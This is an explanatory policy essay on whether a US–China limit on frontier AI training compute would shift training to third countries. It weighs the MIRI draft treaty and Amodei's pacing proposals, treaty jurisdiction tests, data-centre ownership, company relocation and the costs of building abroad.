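# Would a US–China Limit on Frontier AI Training Push It into Third Countries?

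## What a US–China limit would be, and where frontier training happens now

A US–China limit on frontier AI training would be an agreement in which the two countries, which host most of the leading AI developers, each agree to keep new models below a set size. Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale yet attempted. No government has signed such an agreement, but several proposals start with the United States and China. A limit on those two would leave some 190 other countries free, and the training it forbids might happen there instead.

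### What a training run needs

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Software shows the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicted the next piece, nudges the parameters in the direction that would have done better, and repeats this over trillions of pieces of text (tokens). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For language models engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb,

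$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about $10^{24}$ FLOP.

Developers do this arithmetic on specialised AI chips. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, which the American chip designer Nvidia released in 2022. Since data centres hold a mixture of older and newer chips, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two. One H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real run gets perhaps 40% of that. Dividing a run's total operations by this lower rate gives the H100-seconds it needs.

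| Size of run | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 5 years | 29 days |
| $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 20 years | 4 months |

The chips need a building, cooling, and cabling fast enough for thousands of them to work as one machine. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs one or two megawatts of electricity, and the largest sites need hundreds. Each site also needs people who know how to run it.

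Many developers rent the chips they train on from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which build data centres and sell time on them over a network. So the developer may be in one country, the owner of the chips in a second, and the data centre in a third (the host state). A limit that applies to only one of the three leaves gaps in coverage.

One reason to cap compute rather than data or ideas is that compute is one of the main things that make models better. Another is that it is hard to hide. An algorithm can be sent by email, but frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can in principle find and count them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative form of slowdown proposed so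 far. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, interviewed for the Associated Press's *The problem with slowing down AI*, suggested a different limit, on AI companies' access to electricity and water.

### Two proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has produced the more drastic of the two. Its researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could well cause human extinction if anyone builds it before learning how to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft agreement that would

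- prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP,
- require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP,
- leave smaller runs alone.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. The coalition would then bring in as many other states as it could, and apply export controls and pressure to those that stayed out. The halt might last decades.

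Verification would depend on tracking chips. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate the existing stock, authorities would track new production, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, outside such a site. A cap this low makes sense because sixteen H100s would need five years to complete a run of the prohibited size, though they could finish a $10^{22}$ run in under three weeks (see the table above).

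A fixed ceiling becomes less effective as algorithms improve, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. On the historical trend they cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After a little over four years at that rate ($3^{4.2} \approx 100$), a $10^{22}$ run would produce a model as capable as a $10^{24}$ run does today. A single invention can bring a larger gain than a year of the trend. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well, which is probably the hardest part of the plan to get agreement on and to enforce.

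Their ceiling is also low. They put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about $5 \times 10^{24}$, so both already exceed it. They set it low as a precaution, because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities. But a low ceiling is easier to break in third countries (any state other than the United States and China). At the chip price they give, 1,000 H100s cost roughly $31 million and could complete a prohibited run in a month. Many governments and mid-sized companies could afford that. Far fewer places would be able to break a ceiling set at today's frontier.

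Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and he wants something milder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the pace at which models improve so that safety work can keep up, and he was explicit that this does not mean halting training. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible. For the last step he ranked the agreements that governments might reach, which AP summarised from easiest to hardest:

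1. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons.
2. Testing of models before release, possibly through a global standards body.
3. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build improved versions of themselves.
4. Full pacing or a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. He argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he thought a global agreement on the fourth level "unlikely". By November he had taken a stronger position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and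 undesirable, and proposed writing speed limits into American law while the United States talked to China and kept its export controls. The ranking is Amodei's own judgement about politics, and he has a commercial stake in where any limit is set.

The MIRI ceiling belongs at the fourth level or beyond. A speed limit would instead restrict how much AI research developers hand over to AI systems and how quickly, which inspectors cannot determine by counting chips. It would also give developers less reason to leave, because a company still allowed to train large models at home, with more checks and less automation, loses much less by staying than one not allowed to train them at all.

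One version between these two is "Plan A", proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes it as a verified US–China deal. The deal would ban using AI to rapidly accelerate AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. It would also make developers publish what their frontier training centres do, and let companies in several countries reach comparable capability. Kokotajlo thus wants AI to spread to other countries, provided that it does so under the deal's rules.

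### Where the talks stand

Whether China would sign any of this is uncertain. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will refuse a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington would need a threat of its own to get China to accept a mutual deal. The two governments have agreed to far less.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' texts are otherwise nearly the same, and both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks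 and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda, as reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents.

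Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two governments had already agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI.

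Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Neither government has come closer to a limit than that, and reports up to late November 2026 mention no cap on training. In the same weeks, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent told CNBC that the United States must stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On Amodei's scale, the two governments have partly reached the first level, with an agreement on one military use but no text, and have begun to discuss the second.

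### Where the computing power is

The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times. That leaves about 5% for all other countries, including the Gulf states, India and the United Kingdom. The article gives no source or date for these numbers, so they are reliable for little more than orders of magnitude.

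It also uses the word "holds" for the American share, which could refer to chips on American soil or chips that American companies own. American cloud providers run data centres on several continents, so the American share is probably larger by ownership than by location, while the share of third countries is probably smaller. Neither measure reflects who uses the chips. If a Chinese developer rents American-owned chips in Southeast Asia, those chips don't count towards China's share by ownership or by location.

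If the figures are roughly right, a bilateral limit that worked within both countries would cover about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power. Whether the remaining tenth is enough for a particular run depends on the run's size. A thousand H100s are enough for a run at the MIRI ceiling. For a frontier run, the remaining tenth matters only if a single developer can gather a large part of it in one place or link it across several.

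### Three kinds of leakage

Leakage here means training above the cap that happens in third countries because of the limit. If a developer in France or the Emirates would have trained the same model anyway, its run weakens the limit but is not leakage. Growth that stays under the cap, such as the spread of capability that Kokotajlo hopes for, is not leakage either.

Relocation is the most visible kind. An American or Chinese developer moves its training to a host state, perhaps along with its staff and legal seat. This is jurisdictional arbitrage, which means choosing where to be based or operate to escape a rule. It requires buildings, power, chips and people willing to move. Its legal success depends on whether the limit covers the company's training anywhere or only training within the two countries' borders.

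Renting computing power abroad takes much less. Through remote access, a developer can stay where it is and use chips in a host state over a network, usually through a cloud provider. Neither staff nor chips have to cross a border for this purpose. Chinese companies already rent computing power overseas, which is why the Commerce Department's November measure covered data centres outside China.

In the remaining kind, developers already based in third countries, whom the limit does not bind, catch up with leaders who have had to stop. They may also gain the leaders' investors, customers and engineers. Trump suggested after the Shenzhen summit that no other country was close to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a US–China agreement without global enforcement,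 they think the next closest actor would catch up, "likely in a couple of years". They expect most other states to join once the two powers lead, so they see this as a danger of an agreement that remains bilateral.

The two-year figure is rough. The evidence given for it is a comparison of AI progress by country, made while the leaders were still advancing, and followers gain a lot from having someone to follow. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models, borrow proven methods or otherwise benefit from the leaders' work. Third-country developers presumably benefit in the same way. They could copy the leaders until they reached the point where the Americans and Chinese had stopped, but beyond it they would have to run their own experiments, with far fewer chips.

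## Which training a limit would cover: place, company, people, chips and market

Whether a large training run in Abu Dhabi or Bangalore would break a US–China limit depends first on how the two governments word it. Each can promise only to use the legal authority it already has. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain the two most relevant grounds for that authority in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct within its territory, as well as conduct abroad that has substantial effects within its territory. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act.

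The host state, the operator's home state and the customers' home state may all assert authority over the same data centre. Which one prevails depends on enforcement power, the companies' cooperation and agreements between the governments. Treaty drafters can choose among five tests for which training the treaty covers, and can combine them.

### Territory

The narrowest wording would ban above-cap training runs on each party's own soil. No other state could object to that, and inspectors would know which buildings to visit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite in support of a numerical cap, is a precedent. It limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons at any place under either country's jurisdiction or control.

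A developer can avoid a territorial rule by training somewhere else. European copyright law already gives developers a small incentive to do this. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, point out that firms could exploit this ambiguity by moving their training abroad while still offering their models in Europe.

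A training run is also harder to locate than an explosion, since an engineer in California can start one on chips in Norway. When Google was sued under an Illinois privacy law, it argued that its conduct had happened on remote servers and so outside the state's reach. The court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs at issue and uploaded them from Illinois. A territorial clause should therefore specify whether it covers a run based on where the chips are, where the people directing it are, or either. If either is enough, a developer can't avoid the limit by renting chips abroad and running them from home.

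### Company

A limit could instead bind American and Chinese developers wherever they train. Such a limit would rest on the nationality principle, which both governments already apply to data. Richardson and colleagues note that each government has laws that make its companies hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

US export controls use a stricter version, the headquarters test, which applies to a company because of where it or its ultimate parent is based. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China or Macau (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS's November 2026 measure applies the same test to large-scale chip rental.

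It is hard to decide which country a company belongs to. A developer can change its place of incorporation with paperwork, but to change its ultimate parent it needs new owners. Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, is British under an incorporation test and American under an ultimate-parent test. Companies can also restructure to stay below an ownership threshold. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any subsidiary owned 50% or more by blacklisted companies. A trade lawyer quoted in Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries* expected companies to restructure in response, and reducing the stake to 49% would be enough. A government can also trade away an ownership test, as it can a tariff. BIS suspended the rule until November 2026 after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule"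 For One Year* (2025).

### People

The nationality principle also lets a state forbid its citizens to do certain work abroad. Under US-person rules from 2022, for example, BIS restricts the help that American citizens, permanent residents and companies may give to advanced chip production in China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that BIS tried to exempt Americans working for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries when it revised the rules in 2023. A training limit would have to drop that exemption, because otherwise an American could still train an above-cap model for a British company.

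A US clause limited to citizens would miss many of the skilled people it was aimed at. Up to 70% of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born, according to an article in Lawfare, though some of them have become American citizens. China's half of the agreement would cover the Chinese nationals among them. Neither half would cover French and Indian nationals once they left the United States, and a clause covering US residents would also stop applying to them at that point.

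The people involved are at least few enough for governments to track individually. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Their draft would let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work. Offering them incentives would also help. The International Science and Technology Center, which dates from 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their knowledge.

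### Chips

A fourth wording would cover any run on chips that a party controls, whoever does the training. Control could mean that one of the party's companies owns or operates the chips, or that its export rules still apply to them. The second meaning reaches furthest but has the weakest basis in international law, since neither principle gives a chip a nationality. The United States works around this by attaching conditions when a chip leaves the country and holding later owners to them.

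Hardly anyone trains large models without such chips. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project outside the United States whose processors they could identify used at least some American-designed ones. A developer can avoid the test by using Chinese-designed chips, smuggled chips, or chips bought before the conditions applied.

### Market

The fifth test bars the finished model from sale, however and wherever it was trained. Its basis is territorial, because the sale takes place on the party's soil. The EU AI Act is the obvious precedent. It covers providers based outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market, put one into service there, or have a system's outputs used there. The stated aim of covering foreign providers was to put them on the same footing as European ones and prevent circumvention. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €35 million or 7% of global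 revenue.

For a training limit, an equivalent rule would bar anyone from selling a model in the United States or China unless the developer could prove that it stayed under the cap. The seller would have to bear the burden of proof, because regulators cannot easily tell from a model's answers how much computation went into it. Losing both markets would be a serious threat to commercial developers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. A developer shut out of the two largest AI powers would have much less to offer investors.

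Yew and colleagues describe several ways to get around the EU AI Act that would also work against a similar US–China limit. A company can keep the model outside the market and have a person abroad act on its outputs, so that only the person's decision crosses the border. A drug designed in Singapore with a forbidden model would be hard to keep out of American pharmacies. The Act also exempts research and some open-source releases, and a limit that copied those exemptions would let developers publish a model above the cap for free.

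The worst gap is that a developer could choose not to sell the model and instead use it to speed up its own AI research, which is what proponents of a limit fear most. A government-funded laboratory also has no customers to lose.

### Four cases

The table applies the five tests to four hypothetical runs above the cap, with the chips in the host state. "American chips" are those to which US export rules still apply. A "yes" means Washington or Beijing would have a legal claim to forbid the run, though the host state might contest that claim.

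| Case | Territory | Company | People | Chips | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory trains in Abu Dhabi | Only if directing the run from home counts | Yes | American and Chinese staff | Yes, if American | If it sells in the US or China |
| Chinese laboratory rents chips in Thailand | Only if directing the run from home counts | Yes | American and Chinese staff | Yes, if American | If it sells in the US or China |
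| Google DeepMind trains in London | No, unless staff in the US direct it | Only if the ultimate parent counts | American and Chinese staff | Yes, if American | If it sells in the US or China |
| Indian company trains in India on American chips | No | No | American and Chinese staff | Yes | If it sells in the US or China |

A limit based only on territory could miss all four. Adding a headquarters test with an ultimate-parent clause would cover the first three, but only chips or market access would give the parties much leverage over the Indian company.

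The cases also differ in who could enforce the rule. China has authority over the Chinese laboratory in Thailand, which probably also depends on chips controlled by the United States, so either government could stop it even if the other did not enforce the rule. In the case of the American laboratory in Abu Dhabi, the United States has authority over the company, the chips and most of the staff. If it were lenient, China could do little except complain and close its market, where American models already sell very little.

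### One company, three countries

Article VIII, paragraph 4 of the MIRI draft covers operations that developers split across borders. Parties "must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", and the listed forms of assistance include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and providing controlled chips. Scher and colleagues say they wrote the clause for cases such as a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. It makes each government responsible for its own part of the operation, so that none can claim the prohibited activity is happening somewhere else.

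That works if all three countries are parties. Suppose the company is American, the employee lives in London and the chips are in the Emirates. Under a bilateral limit, only the United States has a duty, which is to stop the funding and supervision. If the company then moves to London too, the United States' only remaining duty is not to supply the chips, and it has no duty once there is no American link left.

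The paragraph also covers research rather than training itself, which falls under Article IV. There, each party agrees not to permit training runs above the threshold by "any entity within its jurisdiction". An American company in Abu Dhabi is within US jurisdiction by nationality, but a government that wanted to be lenient could read the phrase as covering only its own territory. That ambiguity would be fairly harmless if nearly every state had joined, but it would matter a great deal in a bilateral limit, so the drafters should copy the list of forbidden assistance into the article on training.

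### Who operates the data centres

A headquarters test can apply to the company that runs the data centre as well as to the developer. How much covering operators would add depends on who runs the world's data centres, which Richardson and colleagues set out to measure. In 2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for projects in 193 countries, and checked the underlying news reports, government announcements and industry sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. Chip counts are public for only a few projects, so the study uses investment as a stand-in for computing power.

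| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies thus run few of the projects but most of the expensive ones. The study combines this with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity stands in the United States. American jurisdiction, by territory or through operators, would then extend to

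$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

of the total, or about 80% if one uses the figure for AI projects.

These numbers are uncertain. The calculation treats every unknown operator as non-American. Where the operator is known, American firms account for about 75% of the investment, and if the same were true of the rest, the result would be nearly 89%. Missing data on China have the opposite effect, because Chinese sites rarely have American operators. The data end in the third quarter of 2024 and include projects that may never be built.

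Even so, the study's findings are a good reason for the limit to cover operators. If no American or Chinese operator could host a run above the cap for any customer, a French or Indian developer could no longer carry out such a run on machines rented from Amazon or Microsoft in Europe. Chinese operators add little by this count, with about 1% of the investment outside China. The clause would still miss locally run sites. Richardson and colleagues found over $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. The clause could also become less effective over time, since a government that resented it would have one more reason to favour a local operator over Amazon.

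### When the whole company leaves

Reincorporation is the hardest loophole to close through treaty wording. The founders of an American developer could set up a new company in the Emirates with foreign owners, and their staff could resign, join it and train a model on chips from a local operator. The training run would then fall outside the territorial and company tests, and the test on people would apply only to those who were still American or Chinese. A treaty could keep binding any company that was based in a party when the limit took effect, but this would not cover a new company that only hired the old one's staff, because it would be a different legal person.

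*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that the US government could use existing powers to stop a frontier company from leaving, and that it would. Moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, so the government can refuse a licence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. Secrecy wouldn't help, since smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier company would need to move millions.

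Redwood Research also says that taking the intellectual property abroad would be illegal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubted that this applies to model weights, the trained parameters. The commenter seems to be right under current rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

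BIS can act more quickly, however, by sending a company a letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to bar foreign nationals, wherever they were, from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from all users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful, because a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model. Commerce later eased the order, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports.

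A developer that emigrates with its weights would be a much easier case for the government. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare, called weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. But the developer would have to receive the letter before a copy of the weights left the country. IEEPA is a less certain fallback for weights than for money, because it exempts "informational materials", and at least one litigant already argues that AI models qualify.

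Redwood Research concedes that individual staff could leave with their private money, but thinks the knowledge they took with them would not be enough to compete with the companies that stayed. Commenters pointed to Mistral, a French developer founded by former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind, as evidence that people do leave and that the US government lets them. Redwood Research is probably right in ordinary conditions, since an emigrant company without its weights or chips would fall behind. Under a limit, however, the companies that stayed would have had to stop, so the emigrants would not need to keep pace with anyone, and a slow start would only delay when they passed the cap. To prevent that, the United States would have to extend its US-person controls to training and find a way to restrict the many engineers who are not US persons once they leave.

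China has gone much further in controlling people. Since early 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By September, the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to a later Bloomberg report relayed in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The number of people affected is unclear.

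The case of Manus, which develops AI agents, suggests what China can do about a company that has already left. Manus started in China in 2022 and soon moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying the company for $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began to review the deal under the country's laws on export control, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the authorities summoned two of the founders to Beijing and then told them they could not leave the country, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. In April the state planning commission ordered both companies to undo the sale. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, reports that this alarmed founders who had hoped to escape the US and Chinese governments by way of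 Singapore.

Beijing succeeded in undoing Manus's sale to Meta, but it had unusual leverage because the founders travelled to China when summoned and affiliates of Manus were still registered there. The order did not reverse the company's move out of China. *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Manus left Meta in August as an independent company. A founder who stayed abroad, with no affiliates or family in China, would be harder to reach. Bloomberg's reporters expect the travel rules to push ambitious engineers to decide earlier in their careers whether to leave, before the state considers them important enough to keep.

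## What a move abroad costs, and when it would pay

A developer that could legally escape the limit by moving abroad might still stay, because it would need a lot of hardware running in the host state well before the limit ended.

### The size of one run

Consider a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 500 times the MIRI ceiling. With H100s running at 40% of their peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, a developer that wanted to finish in 90 days would need

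$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 90 \times 86{,}400} \approx 160{,}000$$

The training run would need about 160,000 H100s, or fewer chips if they were newer. Nvidia's GB200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, according to *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), so 64,000 of them would be enough.

In December 2025, OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s on a little over 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. At that ratio, a training run on 64,000 of these chips would need about 130 megawatts. The same run on H100s would need between 160 and 320 megawatts.

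Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, also estimates that a large American data centre costs its owner $8.5 million per megawatt each year, including wear on the chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals in mid-October, citing an index it does not name. Advertised prices were higher, at $3.53 an hour.

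| Way to get the computing power | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Build a 130-megawatt site | $5.7 billion, including $3.9 billion of IT hardware |
| Own that site for 90 days | $270 million |
| Rent 160,000 H100s for 90 days | $950 million |
| Rent 160,000 H100s for a year | $3.8 billion |

A developer would struggle to rent on the ninety-day terms. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that most large providers want contracts of at least a year, and that AI laboratories usually rent clusters of 50 megawatts or more for four or five years.

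Frontier AI companies can afford these sums. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, so the site would cost less than 1% of that.

The run is also at the small end of what now counts as frontier training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues already describe a 100-megawatt data centre as too small for frontier training. A run ten times larger would need 1.3 gigawatts and about $57 billion of construction to finish in the same 90 days. Developers also do many experiments before a final run. They could do the smaller ones at home under the cap, but they would have to move some larger ones abroad too.

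### What a mover must obtain

A developer without a site abroad needs chips, power and a building, and each can take a long time to get. The table uses figures from SemiAnalysis for chips and from Phillips-Robins and colleagues for power and buildings. The waits overlap, so the total delay is shorter than their sum.

| Need | Typical wait | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Months. By spring 2026, customers had booked all capacity due online before August or September | Use chips already abroad |
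| Power equipment | More than two years for a large transformer in North America, and two to three years or more for a large gas turbine | Smaller generators on site, in one to two years |
| A working data centre | 22 to 42 months from approval to first operation, depending on the country | 13 to 18 months at the quickest American sites |
| Full capacity | About another year for a 100-megawatt site | Start training on part of the site |

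The 22 to 42 months exclude the search for a site and the early permits. Moving into an empty building would save some time, but the racks, cooling and network would still have to be installed, so Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and the first working servers. The fastest build may be xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI expected to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Few host states could match that speed for a newly arrived foreign company.

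Financing can also delay a project. Developers that borrow often have to secure the money before construction, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that delays can then cause a deal to collapse. Cloud companies usually borrow against a long contract with an AI laboratory. If the US government might void that contract, a bank would presumably want a higher return or refuse to lend. Lenders already charge more for AI-linked corporate debt. An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) puts the extra interest at around 1.15 percentage points, against 0.78 for comparable borrowers in general.

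The developer also needs its key researchers, perhaps a few hundred people, though they can work remotely unless the limit covers them. It must protect its model weights too. For American chips in the Gulf, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended that operators follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on securing AI systems, remove equipment from blacklisted Chinese suppliers and cut ownership ties with China. A developer defying the limit would have to meet that standard without its own government's help, and both the US and China would have a motive to break in.

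Ordinary cost differences between countries matter little compared with all this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and changed one factor at a time. A one-year delay reduced its value by $543 million, doubling the price of electricity by $441 million, and removing state tax breaks by $338 million. Chips and servers account for 70% to 80% of the construction cost, and they cost about the same everywhere. The researchers acknowledge that the model relies on public data and many assumptions, but the ordering is plausible. Delay would be even more expensive under a temporary limit, because a data centre built to escape the limit could not make up the lost year, while an ordinary one that opens a year late earns most of its money a year later.

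### When a move would pay

A simple inequality shows how these things combine. It is an original simplification, not a formula from the literature, and most of the inputs below are guesses. A move pays if

$$V(T - B)(1 - q) > C + qL$$

where

- $V$ is the monthly value of training above the cap, over and above what the same chips would earn on permitted work,
- $T$ is the number of months the developer expects the limit to last,
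- $B$ is the delay before training can start abroad,
- $q$ is the chance that a government stops the developer,
- $C$ is the extra cost of moving,
- $L$ is the further loss if a government does stop it.

The left side is what the developer expects to gain, and the right side is what it expects to lose. The developer gets $V$ for each month that remains after the delay, but only if nobody stops it. If $B$ is longer than $T$, the site opens after the limit has ended, so the move can't pay at any value of $V$.

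Suppose the chance of being stopped is 30% and $L$ is $10 billion: $4 billion of chips and $6 billion of fines and lost business. A developer that has to build a new site abroad needs 36 months to reach full capacity and spends an extra $2 billion, roughly the price of the building and its power supply. A developer that already has a site abroad can start at once and spends an extra $200 million. The table shows the smallest $V$ at which each developer would move.

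| Length of limit | New site abroad | Existing site abroad |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Never pays | $380 million a month |
| Ten years | $85 million a month | $38 million a month |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a site earns nearly $200 million a month per 100 megawatts in ordinary business, or about $260 million for a 130-megawatt site. The owner of an existing site would therefore need forbidden training to be worth about 15% more than permitted work under a ten-year limit, and about two and a half times as much under a one-year limit.

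A short limit would cause hardly any new construction abroad, so leakage would come from sites that already exist. Relocation is a much greater risk for proposals to halt training for decades than for proposals to pause it for a year, because a long limit gives developers time to build.

Enforcement matters more than construction costs. For a new site under a ten-year limit, the break-even value is $24 million a month if the developer runs no risk of being stopped, and about $360 million a month if the chance of being stopped is 70%.

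Using a single expected length for the limit makes a move look less attractive than it is. If developers think the limit will last either one year or ten, with equal odds, the average is 66 months, which leaves 30 months after a 36-month delay. But the developer would train abroad for 84 months in the ten-year case and not at all in the one-year case, an average of 42 months. Uncertainty about how long a limit will last therefore strengthens the case for building a site abroad as insurance, particularly if the site can earn money from permitted work in the meantime.

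Developers can also shorten $B$ by starting early. Two governments would need months or years to negotiate a limit, and developers could start building abroad when the talks began. Some of that construction will happen even without a limit. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 American data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Brussels Times, and some of the demand for those projects may well move abroad. The resulting sites would make later leakage cheaper, though they would not be leakage themselves.

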